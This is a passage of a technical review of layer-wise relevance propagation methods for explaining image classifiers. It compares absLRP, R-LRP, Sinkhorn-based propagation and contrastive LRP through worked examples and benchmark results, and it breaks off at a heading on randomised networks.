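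RAP does well in local consistency on VGG-16, scoring 0.383 on ImageNet against 0.396 for absLRP, but it loses to absLRP because of its low contrastiveness (0.202). Its near-zero scores on ResNet-50 are hard to reconcile with the good results Nam and colleagues report for the same architecture. The two teams may have handled the residual blocks differently.

Vukadin and colleagues also used established measures. ROAD is a form of pixel-flipping that replaces pixels with averages of their neighbours. The Lipschitz estimate measures sensitivity to small changes in the picture, as in the tests of pruned LRP. Focus uses a mosaic of two pictures from the target class and two from other classes, and measures the share of positive relevance that falls on the target-class pictures, so an even spread scores 0.5. The next table gives results for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

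| Method | ROAD, most relevant first (lower is better) | ROAD, least relevant first (higher is better) | Lipschitz (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.184 | 0.792 | 0.230 | 0.885 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.177 | 0.818 | 0.130 | 0.886 |
| cLRP | 0.229 | 0.790 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Z-plus | 0.199 | 0.762 | 0.126 | 0.506 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.226 | 0.776 | 0.087 | 0.535 |
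| RAP | 0.216 | 0.770 | 0.176 | 0.482 |

absLRP is still among the best methods, but Guided Grad-CAM equals or beats it on every measure. Z-plus is statistically indistinguishable from absLRP when the most relevant pixels go first, although its GAE score is practically zero. RAP's Focus score of 0.482 is slightly worse than an even spread, so its heatmap hardly depends on which pictures in the mosaic belong to the class. Users may not even be able to check this for themselves. OpenXAI Project's *RAP*, a software implementation, accepts a target class but then explains the network's top prediction regardless.

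The measures give the most conflicting results for the vision transformer. On ImageNet, absLRP has the highest GAE score (0.075), ahead of HiResCAM (0.047), a relative of Grad-CAM. But in the ROAD test that removes the most relevant pixels first, absLRP is the second worst of eight methods with 0.457, while Grad-CAM is best with 0.317. absLRP also has a lower Focus score than HiResCAM (0.826 against 0.913), though it is the least sensitive to small changes.

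An ablation on the transformer gives some support for propagating through every operation. Stopping at the patches reduced the GAE score on ImageNet from 0.075 to 0.041. Using only the values in the attention layers gave 0.064, and using only the queries and keys gave 0.037.

### Proposing a method together with its yardstick

A team that designs a method and a measure together is likely to build the same idea of a good explanation into both. The choice of starting values makes absLRP contrastive, and GAE multiplies the rest of its score by contrastiveness. Any method that produces the same heatmap for every class therefore scores close to zero, however faithful it is to the predicted class. This explains most of the gap between absLRP and z-plus. The gap does not show that the new denominator is better, because Vukadin and colleagues didn't test absLRP without the contrast or z-plus with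 absLRP's starting values.

RAP's results suggest that the effect of adding the contrast is hard to predict. Adding it raised RAP's contrastiveness on VGG-16 from 0.202 to 0.542 but lowered its local consistency from 0.383 to 0.106, so the overall score fell.

GAE also has a weakness that Vukadin and colleagues criticise in other measures. They argue that pixel-flipping measures how similar two explanation methods are, since the change in the score after removing pixels is itself a kind of explanation. But the faithfulness part of GAE also compares each heatmap with the output of another explanation method, a map built from gradient times input. absLRP is mathematically related to gradient times input, although this alone doesn't guarantee a good score, since gradient times input itself reached a local consistency of only 0.076 on VGG-16.

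To validate GAE, the team looked at the five best-scoring and five worst-scoring absLRP heatmaps among 1,024 ImageNet pictures for VGG-16, and did the same for the transformer. The best were sparse and centred on the object, while the worst were scattered and noisy. This shows that GAE scores match people's preferences in heatmaps, but those preferences were also the reason for wanting sparse heatmaps. A stronger check would use pictures in which the evidence is already known, as in CLEVR-XAI.

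To its credit, the paper reports the tie with cLRP and the established measures on which absLRP does less well. Those measures are the better guide to absLRP's quality, and it ranks near the top on them for VGG-16. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, cLRP was better than absLRP on two of the four measures and statistically level on the other two. Neither Nam's team nor Vukadin's compared its method with the composite of epsilon and alpha-beta, so it remains unknown whether weighing contributions by absolute size improves on choosing the right rule for each layer.

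## Removing unstable divisions and choosing a reference flow: R-LRP and Sinkhorn propagation

The basic rule and absLRP both divide by a neuron's net input, which can be close to zero. The epsilon rule only reduces this problem. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that large positive and negative contributions can still cancel under the epsilon rule, which magnifies relevance in very deep networks. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, avoid the problem by dividing by the number of contributors instead of their sum. A year later, they proposed a general account of propagation rules and derived new ones from it.

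### Dividing by a count

Relative LRP, or R-LRP, uses the rule

R_i = (m_i / N) Σ_j ( z_ij / n_j ) R_j

Here n_j is the number of neurons that feed upper neuron j, m_i is the number of upper neurons that neuron i feeds, and N is the size of the upper layer. The network's architecture fixes all three, so there is nothing to tune and no denominator near zero.

In the four-neuron example, with contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −2 and a relevance of 8, R-LRP assigns the neurons 12, 6, 2 and −4. If the last contribution changes to −9.9, the first three neurons still receive 12, 6 and 2, whereas under the basic rule their shares would grow 80-fold.

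The proportions are the same as under the basic rule when there is a single upper neuron, but they change when there are several. Suppose neurons X and Y feed two upper neurons, A and B. X and Y contribute 10 and −9.9 to A, and 1 and 3 to B. The class score is the sum of the activations of A and B, 0.1 + 4 = 4.1.

| | X | Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 11 | −6.9 | 4.1 |
| R-LRP | 5.1 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
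| R-LRP, rescaled to the score | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Fall in the score if the neuron is set to zero | 1.1 | −6.9 | |

R-LRP almost ignores A because A is barely active. This works well for X, because the basic rule greatly exaggerates the effect of removing it. But R-LRP wrongly gives Y positive relevance. Y was suppressing A, so removing Y would raise the score by 6.9.

Dividing relevance by activation, as in the proof for the basic rule, shows what R-LRP computes. With q_i = R_i / a_i, and leaving out the counts, the rule becomes

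q_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j q_j

Gradient times input would have 1 in place of the factor a_j for every active neuron. R-LRP therefore multiplies each path's contribution by the activations of all the neurons along it. Over VGG-16's 15 layers of neurons, a path with twice the activation in each layer counts about 33,000 times as much. This would explain why R-LRP's maps concentrate on few pixels.

The factor m_i also favours well-connected pixels. A corner pixel feeds fewer neurons than one in the middle, so its sum already has fewer terms, and m_i reduces it further.

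### What "conserved up to a factor" means

Nyiri and Gibaru state that R-LRP satisfies conservation up to a factor that is the same for all pixels. This is a weak requirement, because any heatmap with a nonzero total can be rescaled to sum to the class score.

Xiong and colleagues use a stricter condition: every neuron in a layer must pass down the same multiple of its relevance. An alpha-beta rule can meet this condition even with badly matched constants, but R-LRP does not. In the example with X and Y, A passes down 0.05 times its relevance and B twice its relevance. R-LRP's values can rank the pixels of one picture, but they don't show how the network's neurons divided the score.

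Residual networks are an exception to the promise of no small denominators, because each block has two paths, its convolutional layers and the skip connection that carries the copy of its input. R-LRP changes the scale of relevance at every layer, so the values from the two paths differ in size, and adding them directly produced visible artifacts. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each path so that its total at the start of the block equals its total at the end:

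R_i = R_i^skip · ( T_end^skip / T_start^skip ) + R_i^conv · ( T_end^conv / T_start^conv )

where T stands for the total relevance on a path. This brings back division by a sum that can cancel. If the convolutional path has a total of 4 at the end of the block and values of 5 and −4.9 at its start, the rule multiplies them by 4/0.1 = 40 and gets 200 and −196.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) divides the relevance between the two paths before propagating it, either equally or in a ratio that reflects their contributions. The two parts add up to the original relevance, so this method needs no rescaling afterwards.

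### Keeping the most relevant pixels

In their main test, Nyiri and Gibaru keep a given percentage of the most relevant pixels, from 1% to 99%, set the rest to zero and check whether the network still recognises the picture. They report most of the results as curves and only some of the accuracies as numbers.

The first network, a small convolutional one, recognised 98% of handwritten digits. The digits had uneven grey backgrounds, and the test used only those the network had classified correctly. All the rules compared soon exceeded 95% accuracy, so this test barely distinguishes between them. Accuracy fell again when roughly 20% to 80% of the pixels remained, and the researchers concluded that pixels with negative relevance also mattered. When they ranked pixels by absolute relevance instead, 5% of the pixels were enough for over 98% accuracy on every digit.

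R-LRP had its clearest advantage on a network that distinguished cats from dogs. The network combined the convolutional layers of VGG-16 with new fully connected layers and classified 98% of 5,000 test pictures correctly. In this test, the researchers kept or removed each colour value separately. With 15% of the values kept, accuracy was 0.81 for R-LRP and 0.62 for the next best rule. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the other rules had preserved very little useful information. Ranking by absolute relevance lowered the accuracy at small percentages, but R-LRP remained ahead.

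The next experiment used pretrained VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50 networks on 2,000 images, two from each ImageNet class, with whole pixels ranked by absolute relevance. R-LRP had the highest accuracy on all three networks. On the VGG networks, the epsilon rule reached only about 2.5% accuracy when a quarter of the pixels remained. On ResNet50, it overflowed unless ε was above 1, and such large values gave poor maps. The gamma rule also gave poor maps on ResNet50, so the comparison for that network includes only R-LRP and alpha-beta.

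With 99% of the pixels, accuracy was about 0.90 for the VGG networks and 0.91 for ResNet50. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute this ceiling to the networks' error rates. But they took each network's own top prediction as the right answer, so its prediction for an unmodified image is always counted as correct.

The baselines are also weak. The printed epsilon formula adds a positive constant even when the denominator is negative, so if a neuron's contributions sum to −0.01 and its bias keeps it active, ε = 0.01 makes the denominator zero. One alpha-beta baseline gives half of the relevance to the negative contributors as positive relevance. In the four-neuron example, the contribution of −2 would get 4 units, more than any other. Every baseline used one rule throughout the network. Nyiri and Gibaru did not test the composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues had recommended, although they cite the paper.

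In a further experiment, the VGG networks reached only 82% accuracy with 99% of the pixels that R-LRP selected for ResNet50. Nyiri and Gibaru take this as a sign that the architectures use different pixels. However, VGG16 and ResNet50 assigned the same class to only 1,178 of the 2,000 unmodified pictures, so the low accuracy may simply reflect their different classifications.

To test localisation, Nyiri and Gibaru used object masks from 12 classes with 680 to 1,140 pictures each. They measured the share of selected pixels inside the mask and their average distance from it. On VGG16 and VGG19, R-LRP's pixels were closer to the object than those of the other rules in all 12 classes. They describe the results on ResNet50 as similar. For "ice cream", no rule placed many pixels on the object, and in one picture the network seemed to rely on other things. They treat these results as only indicative,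 partly because many of the masks were poor.

### Relevance as a flow that must balance

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) returns to exact conservation and describes relevance as a flow through the network's connections. The explained output receives the class score, the other outputs receive nothing, and every hidden neuron must pass down exactly what it receives. Each bias counts as an input fixed at 1, so the flow ends at pixels and biases.

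Many flows balance in this way, including those of the basic rule, z-plus and the flat rule. Gibaru and Nyiri look for the balanced flow closest to a reference, which gives each connection a number ρ_ij taken from the network's ordinary run on the picture.

Their measure of closeness is relative entropy, which compares two ways of dividing a whole:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log( p_i / q_i )

Relative entropy is zero if the two divisions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, z-plus divides relevance among the three positive contributors in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an equal split has a relative entropy of 0.24 to that division. The distance between a whole flow and its reference is the sum of these values over all neurons, weighted by each neuron's relevance.

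The minimum is always zero. One starts with the class score, divides it in the proportions of the reference, adds up what each lower neuron receives and repeats this down to the pixels. Only one balanced flow matches the reference's proportions at every neuron that has relevance:

π_ij = ( ρ_ij / Σ_k ρ_kj ) R_j

where π_ij is the relevance that passes from j to i. This is an ordinary propagation rule with ρ in place of the contributions, and different references give different rules. The table shows this for the four-neuron example.

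| Rule | Reference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, 3, 1, −2 | 6, 3, 1, −2 |
| Z-plus | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 4.8, 2.4, 0.8, 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2, −1 | 9.6, 4.8, 1.6, −8 |
| Flat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The basic rule uses the contributions themselves as its reference flow, and z-plus uses only the positive ones. Alpha-beta scales the positive contributions to add up to α and the negative ones to add up to −β. Gibaru and Nyiri don't discuss the flat rule, but it can be derived in the same way if every contribution is nonzero. The epsilon rule and R-LRP don't fit the scheme because their flows don't balance.

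If a reference has no negative values, its proportions are the step probabilities of a random walker, as in excitation backprop. If it has negative values, Gibaru and Nyiri rescale the absolute values of the proportions to add up to 1 and separately require the signs to match. Without the rescaling, a mismatch could have a lower relative entropy than a perfect match, which has 0. For example, if the reference's proportions are 2 and −1, putting their absolute values into the formula would give the split 2/3 and 1/3 a relative entropy of −log 3.

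Any division of relevance can serve as a reference, so the theorem doesn't show which rule is best. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that it neither selects a reference nor guarantees faithfulness. The theorem is more useful for finding where a rule stops conserving relevance. For example, a neuron might have relevance 12 and contributions of 2, 1 and 1. Because none of these are negative, the usual alpha-beta rule with α = 2 passes down 24 units. In the paper's small example, this raises the total at the inputs from 6 to 18. The corrected version, LRPN, uses z-plus at such neurons and passes down 6, 3 and 3.

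### Weights that follow a neuron's activity

LRPN also lets each neuron have its own balance between positive and negative contributors. Let h_j be the fraction of neuron j's relevance that goes to the positive ones, so that 1 − h_j goes to the negative ones. Z-plus sets h_j to 1, and alpha-beta with α = 2 sets it to 2. The activity-dependent version uses

h_j = a_j / (largest activation in the layer)

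Gibaru and Nyiri compare this to Hebb's principle in neuroscience, which says that connections between cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. The comparison is loose, since the network's weights don't change.

In the four-neuron example, the upper neuron has an activation of 8. If the largest activation in its layer is 10, h is 0.8 and the shares are 3.84, 1.92, 0.64 and 1.6. If the largest is 40, h is 0.2 and the shares are 0.96, 0.48, 0.16 and 6.4. The neuron that lowered the activation then receives most of the relevance, all of it positive, so, as with RAP, positive relevance no longer means support for the class.

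### Sinkhorn propagation

The rules so far match the reference's proportions at each neuron, but they ignore the size of the reference on different connections. Sinkhorn relevance propagation (SRP) compares the flow with the reference connection by connection. For a reference without negative values, it minimises

Σ ( π_ij log( π_ij / ρ_ij ) − π_ij + ρ_ij )

over all balanced flows that bring the class score to the output. The derivative of each term with respect to π_ij is log(π_ij / ρ_ij). Each balance condition adds a Lagrange multiplier ν, a number that enforces the condition. At the minimum, the derivative must equal the difference between the multipliers at the two ends of the connection, log(π_ij / ρ_ij) = ν_j − ν_i. With φ = e^ν, this gives

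π_ij = ρ_ij φ_j / φ_i

The number φ is called a potential. Pixels and biases have no balance condition, so their potential is 1. The others have to make every neuron balance, and the program finds them by updating one at a time. For a hidden neuron v and the output o, the updates are

φ_v = √( Σ_w ρ_vw φ_w / Σ_u ( ρ_uv / φ_u ) )

φ_o = score / Σ_u ( ρ_uo / φ_u )

where u runs over the neurons below and w over those above.

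The paper's smallest example has one input, two hidden neurons and an output with a score of 5. The reference is 1 on both connections from the input, 4 from the first hidden neuron to the output and 1 from the second. It doesn't balance at the first hidden neuron, which has 1 below and 4 above. In the next table, all potentials start at 1, and each round updates the hidden neurons before the output.

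| | φ, first hidden | φ, second hidden | φ, output | Lower flows | Upper flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Round 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 2, 1 | 3.33, 1.67 |
| Round 2 | 2.58 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 2.58, 1.29 | 3.33, 1.67 |
| Round 3 | 2.93 | 1.47 | 2.44 | 2.93, 1.47 | 3.33, 1.67 |
| Limit | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.33, 1.67 | 3.33, 1.67 |

Z-plus uses only the upper connections, so it would send 4 units through the first hidden neuron and 1 through the second. SRP also uses the equal reference values below, so it sends a more even 3.33 and 1.67.

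Because of this compromise, two networks that give the same answer for every picture can get different SRP heatmaps. For example, multiplying a hidden neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 does not change the network's output. Z-plus still sends 4 units through the first hidden neuron after this change, but SRP sends 4.29. Sarpong and Commey caution that LRP in general has the desired invariance only for standard rules on certain architectures, but SRP lacks it even in this simple case.

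By default, SRP uses the positive contributions as its reference. A signed version, SRP₁, starts from the z-plus flow and adds the negative contributions at the same scale. Relevance on a negative connection flows back towards the output, so pixels can have negative relevance.

### Results on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri tested six rules on VGG-16. They measured faithfulness by ABPC (higher is better), blurring blocks of 16 by 16 pixels in 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They measured localisation by relevance mass accuracy, using absolute values, on 200 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. They measured class dependence on 50 photographs by the rank correlation between the absolute heatmaps for the network's first and second choices, where 1 means that the pixels have the same ranking in both.

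| Rule | ABPC | Mass accuracy | Relevance left to biases | Correlation between classes | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.053 | 0.736 | 92% | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Z-plus | 0.431 | 0.816 | 16% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Alpha-beta (LRPN), α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 32% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Activity-dependent | 0.419 | 0.785 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| SRP | 0.329 | 0.642 | 9% | 1.00 | 22 |
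| SRP₁ | 0.427 | 0.820 | 40% | 1.00 | 93 |
| Random | −0.001 | 0.577 | – | – | – |

All six rules conserved the class score to within rounding error. Neither the activity-dependent weights nor the Sinkhorn rules were more faithful than z-plus. SRP followed edges and textures, and localised only slightly better than a random map. SRP₁ nearly matched z-plus but took almost 600 times as long.

Gibaru and Nyiri designed and tested these rules themselves, as they had done with R-LRP. The figures are more credible because the new rules do no better here than the old ones. But they left out both R-LRP and the composite, so we can't tell from the table whether either of their papers improved on standard practice.

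The basic rule has a low ABPC because half of its relevance is negative and the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so positive and negative values largely cancel when the program adds up a block. This cancellation also explains why the relevance of all the pixels adds up to only 8% of the score. Only the basic rule's heatmap changed noticeably with the class. For the other five rules, the choice of class affects only how relevance leaves the output layer, and the layers below remove almost all of the difference.

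To test stability, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, which changed the class score by a median of 0.000005. The noise switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed the largest input in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The basic rule's heatmap changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for z-plus, 0.073% for alpha-beta and 0.11% for the activity-dependent rule.

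The difference comes from neurons whose contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 6 and −6, so that its total input is 0 and it is just inactive, and has a weight of 1 to the output. If noise raises its total input to 0.001, the basic rule suddenly passes down about 6 and −6, while z-plus passes down only about 0.001, matching the neuron's activation. However, when a different neuron becomes the largest in a max-pooling window, every rule moves the window's relevance to that neuron. A change of 1.5% would be hard to see in a heatmap, and the experiment doesn't show how the rules respond to stronger noise.

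### Results on ConvNeXt-Tiny

ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, is harder for these rules. It has residual connections and uses GELU, a smooth activation function that can output negative values, so activations can be negative and a neuron may have no positive contributors. Z-plus lost a median of 45% of the class score at such neurons. The version with LRPN's fallback, which divides relevance among the negative contributors when there are no positive ones, lost none. Alpha-beta with α = 2 also conserved the total, but its absolute relevances summed to 21 times the score.

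The activity-dependent rule had the highest ABPC, 0.249, against 0.216 for both the basic rule and z-plus with the fallback. When everything except the rule's top 10% of pixels was blurred, the network still recognised 47% of the photographs, compared with 41% for z-plus with the fallback. Dividing by the largest activation can make h negative here, so the researchers also tried rescaling each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1, which raised the share to 53%.

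These are the best results for the activity-dependent weights, but they come from one network and 200 photographs. On VGG-16, the same weights gave slightly less faithful explanations than z-plus, so the advantage may depend on negative activations.

The basic rule's heatmaps also differ from those of gradient times input on this network, with a rank correlation of only 0.12. The basic rule had a much higher ABPC, 0.216 compared with 0.063. This agrees with the earlier result that the two methods are equivalent only for ReLU networks.

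### Which neurons carry the evidence from a cat's head

The flow account can also show which hidden neurons carry the relevance of a region of the picture. For neuron v and region M, this is

R_v(M) = R_v · f_v(M)

where f_v(M) is the fraction of v's relevance that ends in M. The program sets f to 1 for pixels in the region and 0 elsewhere, then works upwards, averaging each neuron's inputs in the proportions of the propagation rule. The result is a case of the joint relevance that Xiong and colleagues define, with a neuron on one side and a group of pixels on the other.

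In the paper's small example, one hidden neuron passes 2 of its 3 units of relevance to one pixel, and another passes 1 of its 2 units there, so the pixel receives 3 units in a ratio of two to one. Doubling these amounts gives the flow closest to the original in which the whole score of 6 ends at that pixel, with 4 units passing through the first neuron and 2 through the second. In optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, the flow closest to the original with both ends fixed is called a Schrödinger bridge.

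Gibaru and Nyiri applied the method to VGG-16 and 200 photographs, 63 of cats and 137 of dogs. They selected these from 581, rejecting most of the others because cropping cut off the head or because the head or body was too small. Annotations divided each picture into head, body and background. The table gives medians. The channels are those of the last convolutional layer, which has 512.

| | Z-plus | Activity-dependent |
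|---|---|---|
| Share of the score from the head | 42% | 42% |
| Share of the score from the body | 22% | 25% |
| Share of the score from the background | 18% | 23% |
| Relevance per pixel, head relative to body | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Channels that carry half of the head's relevance | 24 | 31 |
| Channels in the top ten for both head and body | 3 | 2 |

The head covered a median of 21% of the photograph, the body 26% and the background 49%. Under z-plus, the head had more relevance per pixel than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. The ten most important channels for the head got 76% of their relevance from it, so the network appears to process heads and bodies through mostly different channels.

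Gibaru and Nyiri note that these figures describe the flow and don't test what the channels cause. One such test would be to switch off the head's leading channels and compare the effect with switching off an equal number of other channels. The figures also don't show that the head is what distinguishes one breed from another. Each rule ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's first and second choices, so the head might receive as much relevance when the explained class is wrong.

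## Whether the heatmap depends on the class and the trained weights

A heatmap can fall exactly on an object without showing why the network chose that object's class. If a picture shows a dog on a lawn and the heatmaps for "dog" and "submarine" both lie on the dog, they only show which part of the picture activated the network. Localisation tests on pictures with a single object can't detect this problem, because any method that picks out the foreground scores well.

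Researchers test whether a heatmap depends on the class by generating one for a different class in the same picture. They test whether it depends on the trained weights by replacing those weights with random numbers. The heatmap should change in both tests.

### The same heatmap for every class

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, compared heatmaps for different classes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the z-plus rule in every layer above the first. For each picture, they made one heatmap for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from its top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for either animal showed both.

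Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU and pooling layers. Inactive neurons and the non-maximum inputs in max-pooling windows get no relevance whichever class one explains, so the relevance always reaches the same places. That can't be the whole reason, because the basic rule has the same restriction, yet Gibaru and Nyiri found on VGG-16 that its heatmaps change with the class.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second heatmap that stands for everything except the target class:

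R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

Contrastive LRP subtracts a second heatmap, R_dual, from the target class's heatmap. Both start with the same amount of relevance. For R_dual, CLRP1 divides it equally among all other classes, while CLRP2 assigns it to a copy of the target neuron with reversed weights, as contrastive excitation backprop does. Because z-plus conserves relevance, the two heatmaps have the same total and can be subtracted without rescaling. Contrastive LRP separated zebras from elephants even where the animals were mixed together.

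Gu and colleagues also made the pointing game harder. They kept only the strongest pixels, up to a given percentage of the relevance, and counted a hit only if those pixels all lay inside the object's box. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, both contrastive versions were consistently much more accurate than ordinary LRP. In another test, they covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the strongest pixel and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell.

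| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The contrast helps a good deal on AlexNet, but by at most 5% on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation does best on VGG-16, although its heatmaps hardly depend on the class. This is possible because the test shows whether a pixel matters to the score, and a pixel can matter to many classes.

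Contrastive LRP can also distinguish between hidden neurons. For a picture of a toyshop, ordinary LRP gave almost the same heatmap for eight neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. CLRP2, a version of contrastive LRP, linked three of them to a lion, a gorilla and a monkey. Covering the strongest patch for one neuron often lowered that neuron's activation more than the others'.

### When subtraction erases the object

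*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) uses a small network to show that contrastive LRP can cancel the relevance of a neuron that strongly supports the target class. This happens because the method penalises all other classes equally.

Suppose a picture contains a zebra and an elephant, and a network with three classes gives "zebra" a score of 8, "elephant" 7 and "submarine" 0.4. Three neurons feed the network's output.

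| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "zebra" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Contribution to "elephant" | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Contribution to "submarine" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z-plus for "zebra" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| CLRP1, before negatives become zero | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP, scaled | 3.99 | −7.99 | 4 |

CLRP1 starts with a relevance of 8 for "zebra" and −4 for each other class. Neuron A supplies half of the zebra's score, so it receives 4 from "zebra". It is also the only contributor to "submarine", so it receives all of that class's −4, which cancels the 4 and removes the neuron from the heatmap.

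Iwana and colleagues instead weight each penalty by the probability of its class. With p_t for the target's probability after softmax and p_n for another class's, the starting values are

R_t = p_t (1 − p_t) and R_n = −p_t p_n

These also add up to zero, but almost all of the penalty now goes to "elephant", which has a probability of 27%, compared with 0.04% for "submarine". Neuron A keeps its relevance. In their examples, this removed a spider from the heatmap for "spider web".

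The method still does badly when the target fills the whole picture or is only a minor part of it. It also has difficulty with similar classes. If the strongest competing class for one dog breed is another breed, the method penalises the neurons that respond to dogs in general. The resulting heatmap can show what distinguishes the breeds, but not what made the network recognise a dog.

Jung, Han and Choi (2021), in *SLRP*, combine relevance with gradients to address the limitations of both contrastive methods. They report less noisy heatmaps that depend on the class and preserve the object. Preserving the object isn't always right, though, because a contrast between two classes should remove any part of the object that supports both equally.

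### Why positive shares run together

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why the heatmaps for different classes look alike. At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies relevance by a matrix. Each column contains the shares of relevance that one upper neuron passes to the lower neurons, and no share is negative. Propagation through several layers multiplies these matrices together, and the columns of the product become more and more similar.

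Suppose every layer has two neurons. One passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the other passes 0.4 and 0.6. Two classes could each start from a different neuron.

| Layers passed | Starting from one neuron | Starting from the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
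| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, and both rows approach 0.571 and 0.429. In the limit, all columns of the product C are multiples of one vector c, so C has rank 1 and we can write it as c γᵀ. For any starting relevance v,

C v = c (γᵀ v)

Because the bracket is a single number, the choice of class can change the heatmap's brightness or sign, but not its pattern.

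The proof assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no lower neuron contributes to both of the corresponding upper neurons. This is common in convolutional layers, where distant neurons take input from different patches, so the columns converge more slowly there than in fully connected layers.

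With negative shares, the gap between columns is no longer guaranteed to shrink. Columns of (1.5, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) also conserve relevance, but their gap grows from 1.3 to 3.7 over five layers. Other rules with negative shares may not keep the classes apart, so Sixt and colleagues tested whether they do on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, with 200 pictures.

One test compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Another test started from random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the two-neuron example, the cosine similarity rises from 0.84 after one layer to 0.99999 after five.

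The basic rule didn't converge. Z-plus did, and so did alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1, which has negative shares. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Very large values of α and β prevented convergence but made the heatmaps noisy.

DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, which is good evidence that it had passed because its rule mixes the signs.

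The composite of Kohlbrenner and colleagues partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, convergence starts only in the convolutional layers, below the layers that use the basic rule. Changing the class can therefore change which regions are brighter, but not which details stand out within a region. On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole picture. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few filters of width 3 can connect most positions.

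Contrastive LRP and contrastive excitation backprop leave the lower layers unchanged. They subtract two nearly identical heatmaps, and rescaling the colours then makes the small difference easier to see. Sixt and colleagues expect contrastive excitation backprop to lose its class sensitivity again in a network with more fully connected layers.

### What counting and thresholding do to the class

A single fully connected layer that shares relevance equally among its inputs removes the heatmap's dependence on the class. In the two-neuron example, both columns become (0.5, 0.5), and no rule applied in lower layers can restore the difference between them.

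Counting only the positive contributors still gives non-negative columns. If two upper neurons have the same positive contributors, their columns are identical. If each upper neuron's positive contributors are instead a random half of 4,096 lower neurons, the cosine similarity of two columns is about 0.5 after one layer and above 0.999 after two. Trained weights aren't random, so this example only illustrates how quickly the difference between columns could vanish.

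A threshold can keep two columns distinct or make them identical. If it keeps only the larger share in each column, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which stay distinct however many layers follow. But (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) both become (1, 0).

Pruned LRP applies its threshold to relevance, so which neurons it removes can depend on the class. Near the output, two classes might have relevances of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Keeping only the larger value for each class gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which widens the gap between the classes from 0.3 to 1. Five layers further down, where little of the difference is left and the first neuron has the larger relevance for both classes, the same cut would keep that neuron for both and remove the remaining difference. A threshold is therefore more likely to preserve the difference between classes if it is applied in the upper layers.

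The closest experimental evidence on whether pruning makes LRP sensitive to the class comes from RectGrad, a gradient method that passes back only the largest products of activation and gradient. Sixt and colleagues set it to remove the lowest 98%, and its heatmaps still converged, so a strict threshold alone is unlikely to be enough. However, RectGrad is not an LRP rule, and the tests of pruned LRP did not measure class sensitivity.

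### Heatmaps from randomised networks

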